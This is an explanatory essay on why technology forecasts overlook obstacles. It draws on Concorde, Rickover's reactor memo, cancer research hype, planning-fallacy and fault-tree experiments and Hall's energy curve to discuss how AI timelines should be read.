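# Overlooked obstacles in technology forecasts: rockets, nuclear power, asteroid mining and AI timelines

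## Technology forecasts and the obstacles they leave out

A technology forecast is a claim about whether a technology will work, when it will arrive or how widely people will use it. Most detailed forecasts rest on a route, which is a sequence of steps from present technology to a stated capability, each of which the forecaster thinks possible. An obstacle is anything that delays or stops a route. From the 1950s to the 1970s, engineers, officials and writers could describe routes to several technologies that then arrived decades late, cost far more than expected or never arrived. Anyone who now estimates when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some level of ability has reason to ask what went wrong.

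Rocket engineers, most famously Wernher von Braun, planned frequent, large-scale spaceflight, but launches stayed rare and expensive for decades. Officials expected nuclear power to make electricity abundant and, in one famous phrase, "too cheap to meter", but many reactors were finished late and far over budget. Writers described mines on asteroids, but nobody has opened one yet.

People who have studied failed technology forecasts disagree about the cause. Some think that seeing a way to achieve something makes forecasters overlook the obstacles. The philosopher Nicholas Agar calls the resulting belief, that what could happen will happen soon, "horizon bias". Others think the technologies were feasible but institutions blocked them. Others deny that there is any general bias, because forecasters also imagine obstacles that turn out not to matter.

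### Possible, demonstrated, routine

In 1950 *Popular Mechanics* quoted Irving Langmuir, a physicist at General Electric, as saying there was "no fundamental reason" why people could not travel at 2,000 to 5,000 miles an hour in trains in vacuum tubes. In *Technological predictions*, an essay on the magazine's old forecasts, Wang compares this idea to the Hyperloop, a much later proposal for the same kind of train. Langmuir claimed only that such travel was possible, and nothing in physics has refuted him. He didn't say when it would happen, so a reader who expected tube trains by 1970 was assuming the date.

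Two other kinds of claim do involve dates. One is about the first demonstration, when someone shows that a capability works, at whatever cost. The other is about routine use, when the capability is cheap and reliable enough for people to use it widely. Routine use can come decades after the first demonstration, and sometimes it never comes.

Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, proved feasible but entered service later and in far smaller numbers than early estimates suggested. Supersonic flight was already known to be possible. Chuck Yeager broke the sound barrier in level flight in 1947, and by the late 1950s an American bomber could reach twice the speed of sound. In 1959 a British government committee under Morien Morgan reported that a supersonic airliner was feasible. Morgan suggested that a 150-seat transatlantic model could be in service in 1970, and the committee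 thought the market might take 150 to 500 aircraft. Concorde first flew on 2 March 1969 and began carrying paying passengers on 21 January 1976. Its makers built 20, of which 14 entered airline service, all with the state airlines of the two countries that had paid for it. The last commercial flight was in October 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it.

So the committee was right that a supersonic airliner was possible, six years early about the first passenger service, and wrong about routine use. British Airways' *Celebrating Concorde* gives the airline's total as just under 50,000 flights and more than 2.5 million passengers, which is a little more than 90,000 people a year over 27 years. How accurate the 1959 forecast was depends on which of the three claims is scored.

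### Four kinds of obstacle

Obstacles fall roughly into four kinds: physics and engineering, cost, lack of demand, and lack of permission. Concorde met all of them.

The engineering problem was that air behaves differently above and below the speed of sound. A thin aircraft with short, swept wings suits supersonic flight, but such wings give too little lift for take-off and landing. Johanna Weber and Dietrich Küchemann, at Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, solved this with the slender delta, a long triangular wing. When the aircraft flies slowly with its nose high, the air rolls up into vortices above the wing, which add lift. Concorde used this wing, but passengers and cargo could make up only about 6% of its weight, against 20% for a Boeing 747, and with 2% less range it could not have crossed the Atlantic.

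Those thin margins made Concorde expensive to run. A full Concorde flew 15.8 passenger-miles per gallon of fuel, while a full 747 flew 46.4. A curator at the US National Air and Space Museum wrote in Air & Space Magazine's *Au Revoir, Concorde* (2004) that the aircraft used a ton of fuel per seat and was one of the most beautiful and impractical ever built. Morgan's committee had expected running costs close to those of ordinary jets, provided that fuel stayed a small part of an airline's expenses. After the 1973 oil crisis, it no longer was. The 747, which did not exist when the committee met, had meanwhile made slower travel much cheaper.

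Demand is harder to separate from cost, since plenty of people would like to halve a journey if the ticket cost the same. What matters is how many will pay the actual price. When Concorde first flew, 16 airlines held options on 74 aircraft, and nearly all of them later withdrew. The British Airways totals come to a little over 50 passengers a flight, in a cabin that by British Airways' own account had 100 seats. (If the total includes flights without paying passengers, the usual load was somewhat better than that.)

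Supersonic airliners did not get permission to fly at full speed over the United States because of the sonic boom, the thunder-like crack that people on the ground hear when shock waves from a supersonic aircraft reach them. In 1964 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had military aircraft make 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months to test residents' tolerance. About a quarter said they could not accept the booms. BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) treats that test as a major reason why overland supersonic travel failed in the United States. In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over the country. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency was trying to prevent the boom rather than the speed, but researchers at the time could not identify a level of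 boom that the public would accept. The document proposes to replace the ban with a limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot on the boom's pressure at ground level. The agency has until June 2027 to settle the noise standard.

The bottleneck is the obstacle that currently sets the pace, and until it is removed, progress elsewhere does not bring the result any sooner. For Concorde, the bottleneck in the 1960s was engineering. Afterwards, cost seems to have been a tighter constraint than the ban. The ban did some of the damage, because it removed most of the possible routes and so left fewer aircraft to share the development cost. But it did not apply over the open ocean, and Concorde lost money there too. British Airways eventually made a profit by cutting back to little more than the London–New York route and raising fares, but that profit excluded the cost of developing and buying the aircraft.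 Even if the boom had been allowed everywhere, a full Concorde would have burned about three times as much fuel per passenger as a full 747. If the FAA lifts its ban, newer and quieter designs will test whether cost is the tighter constraint.

### Inside views and outside views

Morgan's date of 1970 came from the plan itself, in which development would begin in 1960, the government would award production contracts in 1962, and the transatlantic model would cost £75 million to £90 million to develop. A forecast built from a plan's own steps is an inside view, while an outside view starts from how similar past projects turned out.

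The British Treasury took an outside view of the same aircraft in 1962. Its officials pointed to the aircraft industry's record of over-optimistic estimates and advised ministers that the latest figure, by then £150 million, might well prove much too low. This warning required no knowledge of the aircraft's engineering. By 1976 the programme had cost between £1.5 billion and £2.1 billion, and inflation accounts for part of the difference, but far from all of it.

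The outside view is not always safer, because somebody has to choose the reference class, the set of past cases that count as similar. The Treasury chose British aircraft projects and their budgets. An enthusiast in 1959 could have chosen the history of aviation, in which speeds had risen every decade since the Wright brothers and jets were displacing propellers on the airlines. That was also an outside view, and its half-century of evidence pointed to supersonic airliners everywhere. Neither choice was absurd, but the enthusiast's left out the cost of flying faster, while the Treasury's happened to track budgets.

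### What an AI timeline is

An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a defined capability. It is more informative when it gives several years with a probability for each, because a single year hides how unsure the forecaster is. An early poll by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, quoted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), asked respondents by what year they would put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10%, 50% and 90%. The median answer for 50% was 2050.

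The table below reverses the earlier format by fixing the years and filling in the probabilities. The numbers are invented. Both columns concern a surgical robot controlled by an AI system.

| By the end of | It removes one patient's gallbladder with no surgeon stepping in, at any cost | Such robots do most gallbladder operations in at least one country |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 1% |
| 2035 | 75% | 10% |
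| 2045 | 90% | 50% |
| 2060 | 95% | 75% |

Each figure is the chance that the event has happened by that date, so the numbers never fall as you read down a column. The forecaster's median, the year by which the chance reaches 50%, is 2030 for the first event and 2045 for the second. The 25% missing from the bottom right covers all later dates and the possibility that the event never happens. If hospitals in some country switched over by 2034, that alone would not make the forecaster wrong, because the forecast gave that outcome nearly a one in ten chance. Judging a forecaster fairly takes many forecasts, and about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance should happen.

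The two columns differ by 15 years for the same machine because the second requires low cost, willing patients and a regulator's approval as well as a working robot. Real surveys show much larger gaps. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues describe the later milestone as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The need for deployment can hardly explain all 69 years, since a machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do any job. Some of the gap probably comes from how people respond to the wording. Sarma and colleagues report that changing how the question is framed can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even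 when the definition stays the same.

More recent forecasters often choose narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In that update, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is much less demanding than the automation of all labour, so the 88 years between 2028 and 2116 do not measure how much the two groups disagree.

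A timeline can also be conditional. The dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a later revision, hold only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so the forecast intentionally leaves out most obstacles that involve getting permission. A reader who repeats the dates without the condition is making a different and bolder claim.

### Hindsight and selection

Old forecasts are the obvious place to learn which obstacles people miss, but they mislead in two ways.

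Once people know an outcome, the reasons for it seem to have been obvious all along. It now seems clear that few airlines would want an aircraft with Concorde's fuel bill, but Pan Am reserved six in 1963 with its own money at stake. Hindsight also makes people forget the obstacles that were overcome. Morgan's first study group, which reported in 1955, judged a supersonic airliner infeasible because short wings would have required enormous engines just to take off. The slender delta wing solved that problem within a few years. Later, computer simulations predicted serious trouble if two engines on the same side failed at twice the speed of sound, but in practice Concorde coped without difficulty. Hardly anyone remembers these as forecasting errors, although experts overestimated an obstacle in both cases.

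The best protection is to go back to what people wrote at the time. Some obstacles went unmentioned. Others, like the cost overruns that worried the Treasury, were set out in writing for the decision-makers, who went ahead for their own reasons. Still others did not yet exist. When the committee first met in 1956, there were no noise rules for airliners and no environmental movement like the later one. Only the first group is good evidence that forecasters overlook obstacles.

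The other problem is selection, because people mostly remember the forecasts that failed strikingly. Much of what circulates from *Popular Mechanics* comes from *The Wonderful Future That Never Was*, a picture book compiled by the science fiction writer Gregory Benford. Turchin observes in *It's tough to make predictions, especially about the future* that the book's title suggests most of the predictions failed, though some succeeded spectacularly. A 1951 item promised a personal helicopter that could land on a lawn. A 1937 item suggested, much more tentatively, that cooking with high-frequency radio waves might become common in the home.

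If a magazine printed 1,000 forecasts and 300 failed, an editor who picked the 50 most entertaining could easily end up with 40 failures. Readers of the anthology would then put the failure rate at 80% instead of 30%. Wang, who read the same book, concluded that most predictions from before 1950 came true and most later ones did not, except those about communications. Wang plausibly blames the failures on hard engineering, expensive energy, products that nobody wanted (sawdust cookies, fat from petroleum) and ideas that regulators would reject. But Wang also warns that the book is whimsical and unsystematic, so the pattern may reflect how the editor chose the predictions rather than how predictions fared in general.

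An anthology of failed predictions also misses the technologies that nobody predicted, however carefully it is compiled. Mobile phones and the internet took these forecasters by surprise, so there are no failed predictions of them to collect. To find out whether forecasters lean towards optimism, a researcher has to set the criteria for inclusion before looking at the results, and count the surprises as well as the disappointments.

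## The view that a visible route hides its obstacles

A planned route includes only the steps its author thought of. If nobody has yet discovered that a metal corrodes or that a tumour adapts, the plan won't address the problem, and checking each step won't reveal it. On this view, forecasts can fail without the forecasters being foolish, because working out how to do something makes it feel close, and a detailed plan strengthens that feeling whether or not the plan is complete.

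### Horizon bias

Agar, Whatley and Weijers (2024), in *How to Think about Progress*, define horizon bias as the tendency to believe that anything people can picture achieving with technology is therefore within close reach. Some of these achievements are close, but it is a mistake to infer that from being able to picture them.

Agar described how the mistake happens in a Project Syndicate interview, *Nicholas Agar Says More*. Somebody offers an appealing vision, such as colonies on Mars or a cure for every cancer, and then tells a story about how to get there. No step in the story is impossible, and each comes with the kind of "scientific detail" that readers know from hard science fiction. The audience looks for an impossible step, doesn't find one and accepts the whole story. This check misses steps that are possible but could take 30 years, as well as steps that the story leaves out.

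Detailed plans can succeed. Agar contrasts Elon Musk's plans for Mars with the Apollo programme, which its engineers planned "to the last boring detail" and which reached the Moon. Boring details are presumably a better sign than exciting ones because people mostly learn them by trying to build the technology.

Agar's main example is cancer. In an essay for Project Syndicate, Agar describes how the physician Sidney Farber gave leukaemia patients a new class of drugs, the antifolates, in the 1940s and produced remissions that nobody had seen before. Anyone watching could reasonably have thought that leukaemia would soon be cured, but the remissions were temporary. A drug that kills 99% of a patient's cancer cells leaves the 1% that resist it, and those multiply until the tumour has grown back. Killing nearly all the cells therefore left most of the research still to do. Agar and colleagues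 add that cancer researchers in the early 1970s expected new chemotherapies to defeat the disease within five years.

The most famous forecast in Agar's essay is about Judah Folkman, a Boston researcher who tried to starve tumours by stopping them from growing blood vessels. In the 1990s two of his compounds, given together, destroyed a range of tumours in mice. The *New York Times* then quoted James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, as saying that Folkman would "cure cancer in two years". Agar writes that two decades later the most notable result was bevacizumab, a very expensive drug that modestly extends some patients' lives. Watson later recalled in *Judah Folkman and endostatins* that the trial of one of the original compounds had failed, and that doctors in China were using it alongside chemotherapy, where it seemed to add several months of life.

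This example supports the view less well than it first appears to. Time's *The Hope the Hype* reported that Watson denied making the prediction and that the newspaper stood by its story. Agar also quotes Watson as repeating the forecast two years later, which is hard to reconcile with the denial. More importantly, the obstacle was already known. That same week the head of the US National Cancer Institute told a reporter "We have cured mice of cancer for decades", and said that it simply hadn't worked in people. Drug companies estimated that trials would take at least ten years and cost as much as $400 million. Folkman was cautious too. The people who got carried away were mostly journalists, patients and investors. Investors pushed shares in the company developing the compounds past $80, before the price fell back to $33.25 by the end of the week. A visible route may have hidden its obstacles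 from these groups, but many specialists could have pointed the obstacles out.

### Rickover's paper reactors

Hyman Rickover, the naval officer in charge of the first American nuclear submarines, had a more specific theory about who overlooks obstacles. In *Admiral Rickover's 'Paper Reactor' memo*, Rickover (1953) divided reactors into "academic" and "practical" ones. An academic reactor is simple, small, cheap and light, needs very little development, and isn't being built. A practical reactor is under construction and behind schedule. It is large, heavy, complicated and expensive, and its engineers are putting immense effort into "apparently trivial items", especially corrosion.

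Rickover's example was nuclear fuel. On paper, a designer could specify uranium rods in pressurised water at 600 °F, with a simple metal cladding to keep radioactive fission products from escaping, and expect at least 10,000 megawatt-days of heat from each ton of fuel. In practice, nobody had got more than 4,000 per ton from fuel elements of this type. Eight years of work at Hanford, the American plutonium site, and at related laboratories had not produced a cladding that performed really well in water even at 200 °F, and at 600 °F uranium reacts violently with water.

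This obstacle was hidden in the strict sense, because no one at the time understood how corrosive hot water could be to the metal around the fuel, according to *Neutrons*, a chapter from a history of Idaho National Laboratory published by the laboratory. Engineers at Westinghouse discovered that pure zirconium resisted the corrosion, but nobody supplied it. Five years after the memo, Gordon (1958) reported that manufacturers could make a variety of fuels to go with zirconium cladding, as long as they carefully controlled the metal's composition and fabrication. Reactors have since passed 60,000 megawatt-days per ton, so the academic designer's figure of 10,000 was well within what was possible. The designer was wrong to claim that reaching it would take very little development.

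Rickover thought that designers who had never built a reactor spoke with great confidence because they were "innocently unaware" of such difficulties, while builders "speak less and worry more". If so, confidence is a bad sign, because it suggests that the speaker has not yet met the problems. Rickover was not neutral, since he had reactors to build, and his memo contains one worked example rather than a count of forecasts. But the memo also contains a second explanation, which does not require psychological bias. Rickover wrote that academic designers have more time and inclination to write reports and give talks. Suppose that ten engineers understand reactors and that the two who have never built one do most of the talking. An official who listens to whoever turns up will hear optimistic forecasts, even if the average forecast of all ten engineers is about right.

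The builders of practical reactors also set their schedules too early, since those reactors ran late. Running into obstacles evidently made the builders worry, but they still did not predict dates accurately.

### Recent success

The blogger Mark Palko has a different explanation for why so many forecasts went wrong at the same time. In a post by the statistician Gelman, *We're putting together a list of big, high profile goals*, Palko says progress from 1945 to 1970 was so rapid and widespread that people naturally expected it to continue or speed up. Researchers as well as futurists often expected hard problems to be solved within about a decade.

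Each deadline followed a recent success. Cancer seemed beatable after vaccines had beaten polio. Engineers had taken about ten years to get from the atomic bomb to a reactor small and reliable enough for a submarine, so it seemed likely that the hydrogen bomb would lead to fusion power just as quickly. The US National Institutes of Health began an artificial heart programme in 1964 and aimed to implant one in a person by the end of the decade, but failed. Palko also lists artificial intelligence.

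Besides the steps of a plan, these forecasters relied on an outside view. They extrapolated from a run of successes, but they used the wrong reference class. Success against polio, which is caused by a virus that a vaccine can block, was a poor guide to progress against cancer, in which a patient's own cells divide out of control. Gelman observes that success persuaded people they were at the beginning or middle of a long upward ramp when they were near its end. Palko's argument fits with Agar's, since someone who has just watched engineers overcome unforeseen problems has some reason to expect them to overcome the next ones.

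Palko was collecting goals that proved harder than expected, so the list can't show how common such goals were. Gelman's readers soon offered examples of the opposite, including farm productivity, which rose enough to prevent the predicted mass starvation. The optimism was respectable around 1970, but Gelman points out that there were always sceptics.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Even a complete plan can mislead a reader who checks it one step at a time. Suppose a route has ten steps, all of them necessary, and each has a 90% chance of working. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten work is

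0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 (ten times) = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

A route can be likely to fail even when every step is very likely to succeed. If ten independent steps each have an 80% chance of success, the whole route has an 11% chance. For the route to have a 90% chance, each step needs about 99%, and few people can tell a 90% step from a 99% step by reading a description of it.

Independence is a strong assumption, because steps often share a cause of success or failure, such as funding. Suppose there is an 80% chance that funding lasts, in which case each step has a 98% chance of working, and a 20% chance that it runs out, in which case each step has a 58% chance. Each step still works 90% of the time overall, but the chance that all ten work is now 65%, because the failures are concentrated in the cases where funding runs out. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, the chance that all ten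 work would be 90%.

Correlation can also lower the overall chance of success. If the steps compete for the same engineers, fixing one may leave too few for another. In the extreme case, exactly one of the ten steps always fails, and each is equally likely to be the one. Each step still has a 90% chance of success, but the route never works. Ten steps at 90% each are therefore compatible with any overall chance from zero to 90%, and the chance is 35% if the steps are independent.

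A forecaster can avoid the problem by asking how likely each step is *given that all the earlier ones have worked*. Multiplying those probabilities gives the right result however the steps are related. The later probabilities will often be higher than 90%, since a team that has already solved nine problems is probably competent and well funded.

The calculation is also easy to misuse. A sceptic can divide the same route into 100 small steps, give each a 99% chance of success, and get an overall chance of 37%, even though dividing a route into more steps doesn't make it riskier. The calculation also covers only one route, while many goals can be reached by several. It does show that a route can pass Agar's test, with no impossible step, and still be unlikely to succeed. Experiments are needed to find out whether forecasters leave steps out.

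### What people do with an incomplete list

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people why cars fail to start. They gave college students a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch (described in Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, *Facts vs. Fears*, 1980).

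Other students got a tree with three of the named branches missing. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility. If the students had allowed properly for what was missing, they would have counted all the failures from the deleted branches under "all other problems". The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

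| Who | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have become | What it became |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 8% | 47% | 14% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 8% | 61% | 23% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6% | 44% | 22% |

People who saw a shortened tree attributed most of the missing branches' failures to the branches that remained. Students who saw the first shortened tree blamed the battery for 43% of failures, compared with 26% among students who saw the full tree. Slovic and colleagues concluded that people effectively did not consider the causes they could not see.

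They also judged the mechanics to be almost as insensitive as the students, but the mechanics' results were better than that suggests. When the same three branches were removed, the mechanics moved about two fifths of the missing failures into "other", and the students moved about a sixth. Only 29 mechanics took part, 13 with the full tree and 16 with the shortened one, so the difference may be partly due to chance. A later study, *Ease of recall vs recalled evidence in judgment experts vs laymen*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, but they still failed to adjust completely.

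A follow-up with lay people is closer to technology forecasting. People who saw a shortened tree, which listed fewer things that can go wrong, judged starting failures from all causes combined to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. Someone reading a plan that mentions three risks is in much the same position.

The experiment shows that estimates depend on which causes are listed, but not that people who saw the shorter list were further from the truth. Nobody had measured why cars fail to start, so the "correct" answers in the table are the estimates of people who saw the full tree, which could be too high. The original paper, *Fault Trees*, also reports that people judged a branch more important when it was split in two, so naming a cause seems to inflate estimates of its importance.

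Psychologists also disagree about why this happens. Fischhoff's group favoured availability, which means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested that explanation against ambiguity (people may be unsure which problems count as "other") and credibility (they may trust that whoever drew the diagram included the important causes). If trust is part of the answer, people should be especially likely to miss omissions in plans written by respected engineers.

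### Imagining an event

Agar's account requires that picturing an outcome makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Carroll reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) that each group then thought the victory it had imagined was more likely, although neither had learned anything new about the candidates.

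How easily people can imagine an event also affects how likely they think it is. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about an invented illness. Some read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the first version made students think they were more likely to catch the disease, but trying to imagine the second made them think it less likely.

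This fits technology forecasts well in one respect. A writer can describe a Mars colony vividly, whereas nobody in 1950 could have pictured the corrosion of a cladding that engineers had yet to test. But once somebody has described an obstacle, the same effect should lead people to exaggerate it. Slovic and colleagues give the example of research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists combine genes from different organisms. When leading researchers drew attention to some remote and hypothetical dangers, people were soon discussing them publicly as if they were real, and the scarier scenarios got the most publicity. So the imagining experiments imply that people will overrate whatever they find easiest to picture, whether that is a success or an obstacle.

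### The planning fallacy

The best-known evidence that people leave obstacles out of their own plans comes from research on the planning fallacy, the tendency to believe that one's own project will go as planned while knowing that most similar projects ran late. In the first study in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses when they would hand them in. The students predicted an average of 33.9 days. They took an average of 55.5, excluding four who still hadn't finished two semesters after the survey. About 30% met their own prediction. When asked to assume that everything went as badly as it possibly could, the students predicted an average of 48.6 days, and fewer than half finished by their own worst-case date.

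A second study used everyday tasks such as writing essays, cleaning a flat or fixing a bicycle. Students expected to finish their academic projects in 5.8 days and took 10.7. They were 74% sure of meeting their predictions, and 37% of them did. Telling some students beforehand that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference, so the students were probably not giving short estimates just to look efficient.

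Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to say their thoughts aloud while estimating when they would finish a piece of coursework. In the 67 usable recordings, 71% of the thoughts were about how the work would go, 3% were about problems that might come up, and 7% were about past projects. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to directly observing people plan a task while ignoring the obstacles. But it did not show that what students thought about affected their accuracy. Students who mentioned past projects predicted no better than those who didn't, although so few mentioned them that the test was weak.

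A fourth study tested whether recalling past experience could make predictions more accurate. It gave 123 students one or two weeks to complete a computer exercise that took about an hour. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work. A third group recalled this and then wrote a plausible story in which the new exercise followed the same pattern.

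| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time | Average size of error, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 |
| Recalled past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 |
| Recalled it and applied it | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 |

Remembering the past barely helped the students, who admitted that they usually finished about a day before a deadline but predicted that this time would be different. When they had to base their predictions on that memory, the optimism disappeared. The typical error stayed the same size, however, because the predictions were now too late about as often as they were too early. An outside view used like this can correct a forecaster's average without making individual forecasts more accurate.

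### Does listing more steps help?

If people neglect causes that aren't listed, the obvious remedy is to list more of them. Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo repeated the fault-tree experiment with managers and tested whether this would correct the bias. Psychologists call the remedy unpacking, and most later work on it has dealt with time estimates.

The early results were encouraging. In 2004 Justin Kruger and Matt Evans asked people how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping. Those who first listed everyone they had to buy for gave longer estimates. Kruger and Evans concluded that people don't naturally break a task into enough parts, and that listing the parts reminds them of work they would otherwise forget.

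Later experiments found that the effect of mentioning a task's parts depends on which parts are mentioned. In *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas gave 152 Italian students a printed dictionary entry and asked how long it would take to format a plain text to match it. Some instructions mentioned quick parts of the job, such as italics and boldface, some mentioned slow parts, such as special phonetic characters, and some mentioned no parts. Mentioning the quick parts shortened the estimates. In a second experiment, 101 students estimated how long they would need to get ready for a date. Students gave longer estimates when the instructions mentioned the first step, taking off their jogging clothes, than when they mentioned the last, putting on the clothes they had chosen. In a third study, mentioning parts that people would have thought of anyway did not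 change their estimates.

Other tests of the remedy have had mixed results. *Backward planning*, a paper about a rival technique, cites experiments from 1997 in which listing the parts failed to help. Huang (2021), in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, found that breaking down a to-do list did not reduce the bias among online workers. Carney (2023) found that listing parts raised estimates only when people attributed the uncertainty to chance. Moher, in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, examined psychological distance, or how remote a task feels, which matters for any forecast that looks decades ahead.

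The first experiment by Hadjichristidis and colleagues is the most interesting for technology forecasts, because it suggests that a more detailed plan can make a goal look nearer. A roadmap that spells out ten easy steps and skims over the hard one would then have the same effect as the mention of italics and boldface. That would also explain how Agar's "scientific detail" could mislead careful readers. But nobody seems to have tested this on an actual roadmap.

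### From days to decades

In all these experiments, people estimated something familiar, usually alone, over periods of minutes to months. Forecasts of fusion power or asteroid mining cover decades, concern things nobody has done, and often come from committees. Some of the findings apply to these forecasts better than others.

The fault-tree result probably carries over. It concerns how people weigh what a list leaves out, and nothing about it depends on how long the task takes. It also holds, if less strongly, for professionals working in their own field. There is other evidence that expertise is limited protection. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed.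 (Because they were all predicting the same embankment, a single surprise could have caught everyone.)

Groups also seem to be too optimistic about time. Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which professional engineers, judging as a group, consistently underestimated how long equipment overhauls in power stations would take. But overhauls are routine, and a team planning one has less reason to invite critics than a government deciding whether to pay for a new kind of reactor.

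The planning-fallacy numbers apply much less well to technology forecasts. Thesis writers took 1.6 times as long as they predicted, and the students in the second study took 1.8 times as long on academic projects. In the think-aloud study, the ratio was only 1.2. The multiplier varies too much, even among students at one university, to be used for a forecast for 2050.

Many of the students seem to have been late because they left the work until it was due, not because they ran into a particular obstacle. In the second study, their finishing dates had a correlation of 0.82 with their deadlines, while their predictions had a correlation of only 0.23. The students had overlooked their own habits rather than a technical problem such as corrosion or resistant cells, and most technologies have no deadline that could have the same effect.

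The evidence also conflicts on who is too optimistic. In a fifth study, Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when someone else would finish a task, and the observers guessed too late, which suggests trusting outsiders over the people with the plan. Rickover, however, advised trusting builders over designers who had never built anything, and in the Folkman affair the man who ran the experiments was more cautious than his admirers. Perhaps the outsiders in these cases knew different things. Buehler's observers had little idea how the other person planned to do the work. Watson had heard Folkman's talk and seen the data on the cured mice, so he could see the route but had no daily experience of what went wrong along it. This explanation would fit Agar's theory well, but it is a guess made after the fact to reconcile two sets of results.

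Supporters of large public projects may deliberately understate the cost and time to win approval, as Buehler and colleagues acknowledge. Even a long record of overruns therefore can't by itself show that planners failed to foresee the obstacles. Documents from the time are better evidence of what planners foresaw.

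## The view that institutions blocked workable routes

A forecaster can judge a technology correctly and still be wrong about its future if somebody forbids it or makes it too expensive to sell. Several writers think the engineering behind the forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s was mostly sound, but law, politics and culture got in the way. *The Anti-Promethean Backlash* (2022) points out that Western democracies reached the Moon, flew supersonic airliners and built nuclear plants, then gave up or stopped expanding all three. It compares this to the Ming dynasty abandoning its treasure fleet. Undiscovered physics can't explain why people stop doing something they have already done, although cost can, as it did for Concorde.

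### Hall's energy curve

The best-known version of the argument comes from the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, in *Where Is My Flying Car?*. Hall noticed that futurists and science fiction writers of the period largely agreed about what was coming. As Peter McCluskey explains in *Book review*, Hall found that their forecasts were about right for technologies that need little energy, and that the more energy a technology needed, the further it fell short of the forecasts. If they had simply been poor forecasters, their hits and misses should have been random.

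Hall scored how much of each prediction had come true. The global library that the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke predicted in 1958 got 150%, and industrial robots got 100%. Moon bases, undersea cities and travel at 1,000 miles an hour for a cent a mile scored far lower.

Hall's explanation is a trend he calls the Henry Adams Curve, after the historian who described it. In *From Where is my Flying Car, chapter 3* (2021), Hall puts the growth of usable energy at about 7% a year over 300 years. Population contributed 3%, efficiency 2% and energy use per person another 2%:

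1.03 × 1.02 × 1.02 ≈ 1.07

American energy use per person stopped rising in the 1970s. Hall argues that most of the forecasts had assumed, often implicitly, that it would keep rising.

The energy shortfall is easy to exaggerate. The economist Robin Hanson, who broadly agrees with Hall, writes in *Elois Ate Your Flying Car* that Americans would now use about 30 times as much energy per person if the trend had continued. He seems to get this figure from 7% annual growth over 50 years, but that rate includes population growth. At 2% a year, energy per person would have grown by a factor of 2.7, or about seven if efficiency gains are included. A commenter on Hanson's post doubts that the curve was ever smooth and sees separate plateaus in the coal and oil eras.

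Hall traces the levelling off to the failure to adopt nuclear power, and blames that on regulation. *Your Book Review*, an anonymous and mostly favourable review, adds the cause behind the regulation, "green fundamentalism", Hall's name for the belief that human power over nature is bad. Even sympathetic readers find this part of the explanation weak. Hall thinks that comfortable people took up crusades against technology to give their lives meaning. Jason Crawford, in The Roots of Progress' *Progress, stagnation, and flying cars*, asks why they didn't take up invention or art instead.

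Hall's evidence on flying cars is more concrete. Molt Taylor's Aerocar, a small aeroplane that could also drive on roads, received its airworthiness certificate seven years after its first flight. Taylor was negotiating with Ford about mass production as late as 1975, and blamed two federal agencies for ending the talks. Taylor said the agencies objected that everybody would have a flying car and that they couldn't handle the traffic. If so, the agencies had noticed a real engineering problem. Hall also says that flying cars would need a completely redesigned air traffic system, since the United States has about 200,000 aeroplanes and close to 300 million cars. Seliger (2020), in a review also called *Where Is My Flying Car?*, thinks the better explanation for the lack of flying cars is that flying is hard, takes a lot of energy and is catastrophic when it goes wrong.

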